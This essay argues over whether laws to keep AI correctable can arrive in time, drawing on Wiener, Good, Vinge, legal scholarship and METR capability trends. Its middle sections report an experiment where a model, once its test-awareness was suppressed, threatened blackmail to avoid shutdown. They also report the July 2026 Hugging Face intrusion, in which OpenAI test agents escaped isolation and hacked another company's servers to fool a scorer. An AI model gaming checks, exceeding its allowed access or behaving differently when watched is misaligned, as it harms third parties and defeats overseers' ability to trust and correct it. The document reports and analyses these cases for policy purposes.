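# Is there time to legislate before machines outrun human control?

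## The argument that laws must come before self-aware machines

Robots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems can already do a good deal of work that once needed a person. There is no general agreement that any of them is sentient, which would mean that it had felt experiences such as pain or pleasure. Self-awareness is a separate property: a self-aware system represents itself as something distinct from its surroundings, and it may do so with or without feeling anything. One argument about these machines concerns timing. It holds that people must make the laws that keep machines under human control now, while machines are capable but not yet sentient or self-aware, and that even now may be too late, because laws take years to work. In steps:

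1. Machines become capable before they become sentient or self-aware.
2. During that period people can still bind them.
3. The period may be short.
4. Law is slow.
5. So law may come too late.

Here, people control a machine if they can reliably correct, limit or stop it, and they have lost control once they no longer can.

Laws often come late, and societies usually survive the delay. A legislature that regulates a dangerous product ten years late has failed the people it injured in the meantime, but it can still regulate the product. The argument for legislating before machines become self-aware depends on the claim that nobody would be able to apply the law after a loss of control. It also depends on control ending at about the time self-awareness begins, which is open to serious doubt.

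The "pre-sentient period" is a convenient name for the time when machines are capable but not yet sentient or self-aware. "Pre-sentient" is not a term of art, but it does appear in lay writing. In *Robot Bill of Rights*, a petition on the White House's public website, J.B. (2015) called for a statement of the rights of "pre-sentient, artificially intelligent beings" before they revolt and overthrow humanity. J.B. had much the same deadline in mind but wanted the law to protect the machines rather than restrain them.

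### From Wiener's driver to a proposed ban

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, made the point about speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common belief that people can intervene in a machine's work at any moment because they made the machine. Machines already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, he wrote, and a person might not understand how a machine was doing its task until long after it had finished. Human criticism of the machine therefore "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener compared this to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react.

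Wiener relied on modest evidence, programs that learned to play draughts and could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He concluded that such programs had escaped their makers' fully effective control, though they had nothing like self-awareness. He compared people who have a working off switch but cannot tell when to use it to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but be unable to stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory might go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

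Wiener advised people who start a machine they cannot interrupt to be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, but he proposed no legislation. Extending his example of the driver to a legislature is not entirely safe, because a legislature does not have to react to each thing a machine does. It can set a rule in advance, as it does with speed limits, that covers fast and slow machines alike. The machines themselves can still change faster than a legislature can act, so that a rule written for one generation of them fits the next one badly. Wiener did remark that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, and a parliament and a fast-moving industry look like such a pair. But his examples of the draughts programs and the driver concern fast operation, so they are weak evidence about fast development.

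The British mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect fast development in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd way to leave the problem of control, because any solution would come from the machine after people had built it.

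Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. A writer who cites the intelligence explosion as a reason to legislate first is using the mechanism Good described to argue against his advice. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, supplied the rest of the argument in a paper for a 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is still a few years off. He expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and its trigger to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved.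 He asked what would happen in the month or two, or the day or two, that followed. No legislature works that fast, so if Vinge is right about the pace, any law that is going to matter must be in force before the runaway begins.

Vinge also comes close to claiming that capability precedes self-awareness. He thought that writing the software for a mind would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware substantially more powerful than the human brain. But a very fast computer that nobody yet knows how to program is not capable in the sense the argument requires. Vinge's reasoning leaves open whether useful abilities or self-awareness would appear first.

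He was pessimistic about laws, mainly because of competition rather than the slowness of legislation. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. If he is right, even an early ban will fail. He expected the same competition to defeat rules built into the machines, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and people would go on to develop the rivals.

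Vinge asserts this more than he shows it, and it has limits. It applies best to a prohibition that binds some competitors and leaves others free, and much less well to a rule that barely reduces a machine's usefulness or that all the main competitors have reason to accept. Vinge allowed that people are "the initiators" and can establish the initial conditions, even if it may be unclear which actions would help. He also took seriously the possibility that hardware progress levels off and the runaway never comes, which would give legislators all the time they wanted.

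In *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun distinguished robots that have self-awareness from robots that lack it. They supported a ban on human-like intelligence in robots, at least until policy makers and roboticists agree on the issues such intelligence raises. The ban would have no fixed end date, so in principle it could last as long as the disagreement does.

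A ban of this kind is attractive because it would give lawmakers more time by delaying the machines. But the ban would itself be a law, and someone would have to propose, pass and enforce it before the machines it covers existed. A regulator would also need a workable test of "human-like intelligence", and a robot that failed the test could still be dangerous. Vinge's objection applies here too, because a country that acted alone would hold back only its own roboticists.

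### Why law tends to arrive late

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that should govern it. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) says innovation is "increasingly outpacing" the ability of laws and regulations to keep up. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe a structural inability of legal institutions to keep pace. "Increasingly" implies that the gap is growing, which would need measurements over time, whereas a structural inability could have been just as large a century ago. The argument about self-aware machines needs only the weaker claim of a structural inability, as long as the gap is wide enough.

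The gap does harm by leaving some activities under old rules that no longer fit them and others under no specific rule. The delay arises because someone has to draft a bill and find a majority for it, an agency may then have to write detailed regulations, and companies may challenge the result in court. Much of this slowness is deliberate, because hearings and appeals protect people from careless laws.

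A second difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched and expensive to change.

Social media is an everyday example. When the first networks were small, a legislature could have set a strict minimum age, or banned certain ways of holding users' attention, with little disruption. But it would have had almost no evidence that such rules were worth having. Two decades later there is plenty of evidence, though its meaning is disputed, and families, schools and shops have built their habits around the platforms. People also disagree about what lesson to draw. Carvão and colleagues report that advocates of precaution connect the current mental health crisis with the lack of regulation, while advocates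 of permissive policies credit those of the 1990s with the modern internet.

A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because legislating sooner means legislating with less knowledge. People who want laws for self-aware machines before such machines exist are choosing to act when change is easy but knowledge is poor. They may well be right to do so if change would be impossible later. But they should expect some of the early rules to be wrong, which gives them reason to prefer rules that a legislature can later correct.

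### A test for whether law is in time

Two quantities make the worry more exact. The lead time of law, *L*, is the time from the first formal proposal of a rule to its effective enforcement. The window, *W*, is the time left before loss of control becomes a practical possibility. For a rule that someone proposes today, the law is in time only if

*L* < *W*

If the proposal comes later, the delay uses up part of the window. With a delay of *d* years the condition becomes

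*d* + *L* < *W*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule takes six years from proposal to enforcement and that the window is ten years. Legislators then have less than four years to study the machines before they must propose a rule. The Collingridge dilemma applies here because every year spent learning what the machines do adds a year to *d*.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a rule in force on time can still be a bad rule or one that developers evade. *L* is also much easier to estimate than *W*. There are historical values of *L*, because people have proposed and enforced rules for many dangerous technologies, but none of *W*, because no society has yet lost control of its machines in the relevant sense. Estimates of *W* are forecasts that depend partly on how fast machines are improving, and Good's missed date is a reason to treat them with caution. What people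 do also affects *W*. The ban that Weng, Chen and Sun supported would lengthen it if it worked, and an international race might shorten it.

To measure *L* in an actual case, and to see where the time went, one needs five dates:

1. **First use of the technology**: when people first put it to work outside a trial or a laboratory.
2. **First recognised harm or warning**: the first accident, injury or serious public warning that people treated as a reason for concern.
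3. **First formal proposal**: when someone first put a rule before a body with the power to adopt it.
4. **First binding rule**: when a rule that people had a legal duty to obey first took effect.
5. **Effective enforcement**: when officials could, and did, check compliance and act against those who broke the rule.

*L* is the interval between the first formal proposal and effective enforcement. The interval between the first binding rule and effective enforcement should also be considered separately, because a statute without inspectors can change very little for years. The time between the first warning and the first proposal is part of *d*, not *L*, and a society that ignores warnings can use up the time it has to legislate before anyone formally proposes a law.

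The five dates need not fall in the order listed. Legal problems sometimes arise before a technology is in regular use. According to *Distinguishing law and behavioral change* (2006), the first court case about harm to an embryo during in vitro fertilisation (IVF) arose from conduct in 1973, about five years before the first IVF baby was born. Disputes over how property and contract law applied to railways also arose well before railways were in regular use. It is therefore at best a tendency for technology to arrive before the law does.

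### The objection that law is never absent

Courts could hear those early disputes because law already existed that might apply. This points to a deeper objection, which Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, has pressed for years. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she complains that people who say law cannot keep up usually don't meaningfully define keeping up. She argues that most technological developments create no need for the law to catch up, because "all conduct, including conduct aided by technology, is subject to law". Killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and the ordinary rules still apply to the latest model of car.

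Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, accepts that technological change often gives rise to legal problems, though she notes that not every technology generates litigation. The examples in another of her articles from the same year, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, illustrate how widely existing legal categories can apply to new technology. Lawyers have used contract law for questions about electronic commerce, property law for questions about organ transplants and criminal law for questions about computer hacking.

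*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the objection more combatively, arguing that new technology-specific law is the greater danger. It argues that technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have inspired wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established firms and discourages experiment. It holds that the better tools are the general ones already available in the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case.

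For AI, this means that some existing law applies to every new machine. If a robot crushes a worker's hand, liability law and product safety rules apply. Fraud law covers a person who uses an AI system to commit fraud. Under the test, these laws have a lead time of zero, because legislators passed them or judges developed them long before anyone built the machine. The general claim that law is slow is therefore false for much of the law.

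The usual reply is that these laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, as when a court awards damages for an injury or a prosecutor charges someone with a crime. But the laws can also prevent harm. A manufacturer who expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and some product safety rules apply before a product reaches the market. For most machines and most accidents, this may be enough.

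Deterrence weakens, however, as the possible harm grows. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so once a disaster would bankrupt it, a worse one costs it nothing extra. A developer who thinks the disaster very unlikely may also ignore it altogether. Loss of control undermines the remedy as well, because a court order to switch off a system is worthless if the company cannot carry it out. Wiener's point about criticism that comes too late to be relevant fits this case better than it fits legislatures in general.

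The argument must therefore be narrowed from law in general to laws that require developers, before any harm occurs, to keep their machines open to correction and shutdown, and that give some authority the power to check. Those are the laws that may come too late. General liability law gives developers a reason to keep their machines correctable, but officials do not ordinarily inspect whether they have done so. The narrower claim also answers Bennett Moses's complaint about undefined terms, because "keeping up" now means that such a duty is in force, and officials are enforcing it, before machines outrun human control.

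## Whether self-awareness is the threshold that matters

In the argument for legislating early, the deadline is the moment machines become sentient or self-aware. If people can lose control of a machine that is neither, a legislature could meet that deadline and still act too late.

### Three thresholds

People easily confuse sentience with self-awareness because a healthy adult has both, but in simpler cases one can exist without the other. A newborn almost certainly feels pain but shows little sign of having a concept of itself. A robot vacuum that marks its own position on a map of the flat crudely represents itself as distinct from the furniture, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Self-awareness in this sense also comes in degrees. The vacuum has very little, and a system that can describe how its makers trained it has a good deal more.

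A third threshold is the ability to act beyond or against instructions. A machine acts beyond its instructions when it does something its operators did not ask for, and against them when it does something they had forbidden. Both are matters of conduct, so investigators can establish them from records of what the machine did, whatever they believe about its inner life. Control is at risk when a machine works competently towards some result and gets round its operators' limits on the way. A plain malfunction, such as a lift stopping at the wrong floor, is not the worry, because the machine is not pursuing anything.

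In the magazine essay *Robot Rules!*, Wilson similarly replaces consciousness with autonomy, by which he means self-activated behaviour, because lawyers can use that concept without first deciding whether machines have free will. His example is a self-learning lawnmower that breaks through a fence and shears the neighbour's cat, whose injuries are the same whether or not the mower has free will. But autonomy is too broad a concept for the question of control, because it includes behaviour an owner may welcome, such as a mower finding a new power socket when its usual one fails.

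### Danger from competence and goals

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that consciousness makes no difference to the danger. He imagined someone inspecting a program and finding that, once it runs, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. The inspector would have no reason to change this forecast after learning whether or not the program would be conscious, because he based the forecast on the code.

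The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set the question aside in much the same way in *Superintelligence* (2014), whose definition of a superintelligent machine leaves open whether it experiences anything. Bostrom argues that such a machine could be dangerous because almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have decent aims. He also argues that many different goals give a machine reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. For example, a machine that has to keep a warehouse stocked will do that job worse if someone switches it off, whether or not it experiences anything.

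Both parts assume that machines can have goals, which the philosopher John Searle denied in his 2014 review of Bostrom's book. He argued that computers have no real beliefs, desires or motives, so there is no real danger that they will rise up against people on their own. Searle may be right that "desire" is the wrong word, but a heat-seeking missile can follow a moving target without desires. For the purposes of control, a machine has a goal if it selects actions by whether they bring some result closer and tries others when those fail.

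Weng, Chen and Sun, who supported a ban on human-like intelligence in robots, gave self-awareness a larger role. In their view, a self-aware robot could have values of its own, a "Type 2" ethics, and would no longer follow only the values people had given it. That would be a serious problem, but it is hard to see why self-awareness alone would cause it, because a representation of itself does not give a system anything to aim at. A machine without self-awareness can also have aims that nobody intended, if its training rewarded the wrong thing. Self-awareness may be one way for machines to develop dangerous goals, but a law that took effect only once machines were self-aware would not cover the others.

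Self-awareness can still make a machine harder to control, because a system that represents its own situation may detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models, the role of an email assistant and planted messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never resorted to blackmail, but its internal activity contained patterns linked to the words "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. An inspector who saw only the unaltered model's good behaviour would have trusted it too much.

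### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a running copy of an AI model that takes many actions on a computer to complete a task. OpenAI had given its agents problems from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and some turned out to be impossible. OpenAI later invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study what the agents had done.

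METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

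Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later. OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' role about nine days after the main attack began and a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

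OpenAI also had an earlier chance to stop the agents. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal system. The company investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the system with a clean copy, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents were exchanging messages on the replacement.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks properly, but they expected the scorer to notice and fail them. "Motive" here means the purpose the agents stated in their written reasoning, which investigators could read. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 gave information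 about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason. Most gave several reasons, and 89 also mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts.

Hundreds of agents attacked another company's servers to defeat a scoring check that they wrongly expected. OpenAI had not set up the check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

All this fits Russell's argument better than the Type 2 view. The agents were trying to get a pass mark, an ordinary aim for a machine under test. They often stated that the attack lay outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent dismissed the problem with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

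Agents gave themselves names, and one chose a name to distinguish itself from an earlier agent with the same task, so they were self-aware at least in a thin sense. Many also helped other agents when their own tasks gained nothing from it, which looks a little like a value nobody assigned but plausibly came from training. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's statement that an internal research model, the main one behind the attack, was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", and that its training had also aimed at collaboration between agents. The agents also did not protect themselves as reliably as a self-aware machine fighting for its survival would. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, often after concluding that those chances were already poor.

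None of the investigators' explanations of the intrusion relies on sentience. METR attributes it to the agents' beliefs about the scorer, their impossible tasks and their ability to pool their work. OpenAI, as Forlini reports, attributes it to an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model obtains a reward by a method its trainers never intended. The logs contain emotional language, and before a risky experiment one agent wrote of an "emotional check" and of what its "gut" told it. But models learn to write from human text, so we would expect them to produce such phrases whether or not they felt anything. Nobody has shown that the agents were not sentient, but the investigators did not need to settle that question to explain the intrusion.

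METR's findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. There were so many records that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the findings about what the agents were trying to do are firmer than any explanation of why. These limits affect the percentages more than the main facts, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both confirm that the agents broke in.

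The intrusion was a failure of control, but people were able to end it. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, and many agents had already stopped on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine. OpenAI could have switched its agents off at any time but didn't know it needed to, like Wiener's owner with a working off switch. The agents also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Lawmakers in the United States responded with bills.

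### Sentience as a legal trigger

A law needs a threshold that an official can apply to a given machine on a given day. Speed limits work because police can measure speed. There is no agreed way to measure sentience, and the most careful method available was not designed to give a definite answer.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues set out that method in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They assumed that consciousness depends on performing the right kind of computation, whatever material performs it. They examined what several scientific theories of consciousness require and listed 14 indicator properties that an assessor can look for in a system's design. A system with more of the indicators is a stronger candidate for consciousness. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that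 had the indicators.

Checking a system against the list has an advantage over asking a chatbot how it feels, because a model trained on human writing can produce moving descriptions of pain without feeling any. But the result depends on the starting assumption. Anyone who thinks only living things can be conscious will reject the whole list, and the list omits at least one prominent theory, integrated information theory, because the theory's standard form conflicts with that assumption. The method also produces a degree rather than the yes or no answer a statute needs. If a legislature set the threshold at, say, ten of the 14 indicators, a company could avoid the law by designing a product with nine.

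A company might also end up with an indicator it never designed. One theory on the list, global workspace theory, holds that a brain consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that all of them can read. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar had emerged inside Claude during training, without Anthropic building it in.

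The researchers first looked for internal patterns that make the model more likely to produce a given word later. They then swapped one pattern for another to test whether the patterns affected its answers. When they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. They replaced it with the pattern for "ant", and the model answered six instead of eight. In another test they swapped "France" for "China", and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match, so several processes were evidently using the same pattern. When the researchers removed the most active patterns, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero.

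These experiments support a claim about how information moves through the model. Anthropic acknowledges that they do not show whether Claude is conscious in the way people are or feels anything at all. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a technical explainer, adds that they do not show the absence of experience either. Another result makes self-description look like especially weak evidence. When researchers removed the shared patterns, Claude's account of what it is like to be Claude became flat and mechanical, and so did its account of what an imagined person was experiencing. The patterns seem to support writing about experience in general, regardless of whose it is.

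Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), who developed the brain theory, went further than Anthropic did, but they urge caution. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they hold that being conscious of something is its entry into the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". By that standard, they find clear signs in Claude of the first property a conscious machine would need, the availability of information for flexible use, and preliminary signs of the second, self-monitoring. They also note key differences in Claude's sense of self and that it lacks a body and lasting memory for events. They wanted firmer evidence that information enters the workspace all at once, as it does in human brains, and later analyses by Gurnee and colleagues provided some.

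If a statute had applied from the day a machine became conscious, the regulator's lawyer could have cited the workspace and the theory that equates it with consciousness. The company's lawyer could have cited the missing body and memory, or Anthropic's own disclaimer. A court that found the machine conscious would still have had to ask whether it was sentient, since having information available for reasoning is not the same as feeling pain. The case could have lasted years while the machine stayed in use. Even a perfect test for sentience would not have helped Hugging Face if the agents were not sentient.

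Legislators who care about control can tie duties to what a system does or is able to do, rather than to self-awareness. For example, a duty could apply if a system can leave its test environment or keep working after an order to stop. A model that detects a test may behave better during it, but engineers can improve such tests and check their results against what the system later does. They can't check a test for sentience this way, because nobody has a confirmed case of machine sentience to compare it with.

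### Laws for the machines' own sake

If the aim is to protect the machines, the difficulty of detecting sentience is also a reason to legislate before it appears. J.B.'s petition asked for something similar. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, made a far more developed case in *Artificial Suffering* (2021). He proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wanted a research programme to refine the ban as knowledge improved, so it might end before 2050 or continue beyond it.

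He worries mainly about scale. Developers can copy software cheaply, so one system that suffers could soon become a very large number of them, and its makers might not recognise the suffering. He thinks a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states that feel bad, and cannot help experiencing those states as its own. On this account, self-awareness matters a great deal for how people should treat machines, even if it matters less for the danger machines pose.

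The moratorium would restrict little work if conscious machines were a distant prospect that only a few laboratories were pursuing. The workspace findings suggest it would restrict much more. If the theory that Dehaene and colleagues defend is right, ordinary commercial training can produce an important ingredient of consciousness without anyone intending it, and a developer who has read their commentary could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. A ban on knowingly taking that risk might then cover most training of advanced language models. Vinge's objection about competition would apply fully to a ban that broad.

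Some critics doubt that there is much to protect. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so current AI is unlikely to have it, though he too thinks that nobody should try to create it. Another objection is that a strict ban could stop the experiments that would show whether machines can suffer. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas would allow such research, and even the development of conscious systems, under conditions meant to limit the risk of mistreatment. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that regulation should look beyond the risks of current technology to credible future developments. His principle supports legislating early but does not require a ban.

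Laws to protect machines could also conflict with laws to control them. Control laws leave people free to shut down and correct machines, whereas laws protecting sentient machines might restrict both. Some American states have already moved away from protection by denying AI systems legal personhood. A legislature can avoid most of the conflict for now by passing control laws that leave the question of machines' interests open, but it can't avoid it forever if Metzinger's worry proves justified.

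### What this does to the window

The time left to keep control of machines, *W*, depends on what machines can do and how well people can watch and stop them. The original argument treats *W* as roughly equal to *S*, the time left before machines become sentient, but nothing in Russell's argument or in the intrusion connects the two.

If *W* is shorter than *S*, a legislature that aims to act before machines become sentient can meet that deadline and still be too late to protect human control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that loss of control becomes possible in ten years and sentience arrives in 25. If legislators propose a rule in year 12 and it takes six years to come into force, it will take effect in year 18, seven years before sentience but eight years after loss of control becomes possible.

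Machines may also never become sentient, as Seth's view suggests. In that case *S* never runs out, and a legislature that waits for sentience will wait indefinitely. Or machines may already be slightly sentient, in a way no present test can detect. Laws for the machines' sake would then be overdue, but their sentience would not by itself shorten the time left to keep them under control.

The intrusion does not give a value for *W*. The agents were persistent and numerous, but an ordinary company locked them out within about two days of the main attack, and people could still correct and stop them. Later agents might hide their activity better or keep their access longer without being any more sentient. How soon that could happen depends on how fast the machines' abilities grow compared with people's ability to monitor them.

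## The pace of machines and the pace of law-making

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, also publishes the most widely cited measure of how fast AI systems are improving. The measure, called the 50% time horizon, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what high scores on existing tests meant in practice.

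METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times most of its hundred or more tasks by having them do the work. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times. For each model it fits a curve relating the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. One way to write such a curve is

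*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length *t* at which *p* is one half. The 50% is an average over uneven results. On METR's earlier set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

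According to METR estimates listed in the newsletter Understanding AI, the model behind the original ChatGPT managed tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 (March 2023) four minutes, and o1 (December 2024) 40 minutes. GPT-5 (August 2025) reached three hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 12 hours. GPT-5's figure differs from the earlier one because METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error.

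METR's tasks then became too short for the best models. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks were long enough. Calibrating longer tasks is expensive because somebody has to spend weeks on each one. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

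### Seven months or four

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. It suspected a faster pace since 2024 but had only six models as evidence. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, later data showed a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released from 2024 onwards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months and 512-fold if it doubled every four.

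The choice between them depends on whether the recent speed-up lasts. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research institute Epoch AI, compared several possible trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's horizon. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers may keep getting gains from reasoning models at the same rate, or they may already have made the easy ones. One of the trends plotted in the forum post slows down, returning to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. METR's November update still found exponential growth on tasks that a computer can mark, but this doesn't show which rate will hold, because growth at either rate would be exponential.

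Epoch also combines many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives for the period since 2024. So the best models across the industry have been improving quickly but fairly steadily.

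Comparisons of speed also depend on the scale used. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal-sized units like those of a thermometer. A one-point gain on an index may not be the same amount of improvement at 160 as at 130. Hours have a meaning outside the test, but it is a matter of judgement whether going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from 100 to 200.

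### A factor of two at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks at the company, where METR's staff saw internal data and results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, though METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

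The factor of two is less certain than that interval makes it look. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, it said. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

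METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computation used for training. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster employees don't speed up the whole company to the same degree, since someone who writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments to run.

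Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

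Legislators should care about when the news came out as well as the number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this possibility nearly four months later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. A legislature that watches only released models will therefore notice an acceleration late, which adds to *d*, the delay before anyone proposes a rule.

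### Tidy tasks and real work

METR gives the models it tests clear instructions and tasks that a computer can mark, but most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are harder to judge. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire, since someone who already knew the project would be quicker. For the November update, it also asked models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

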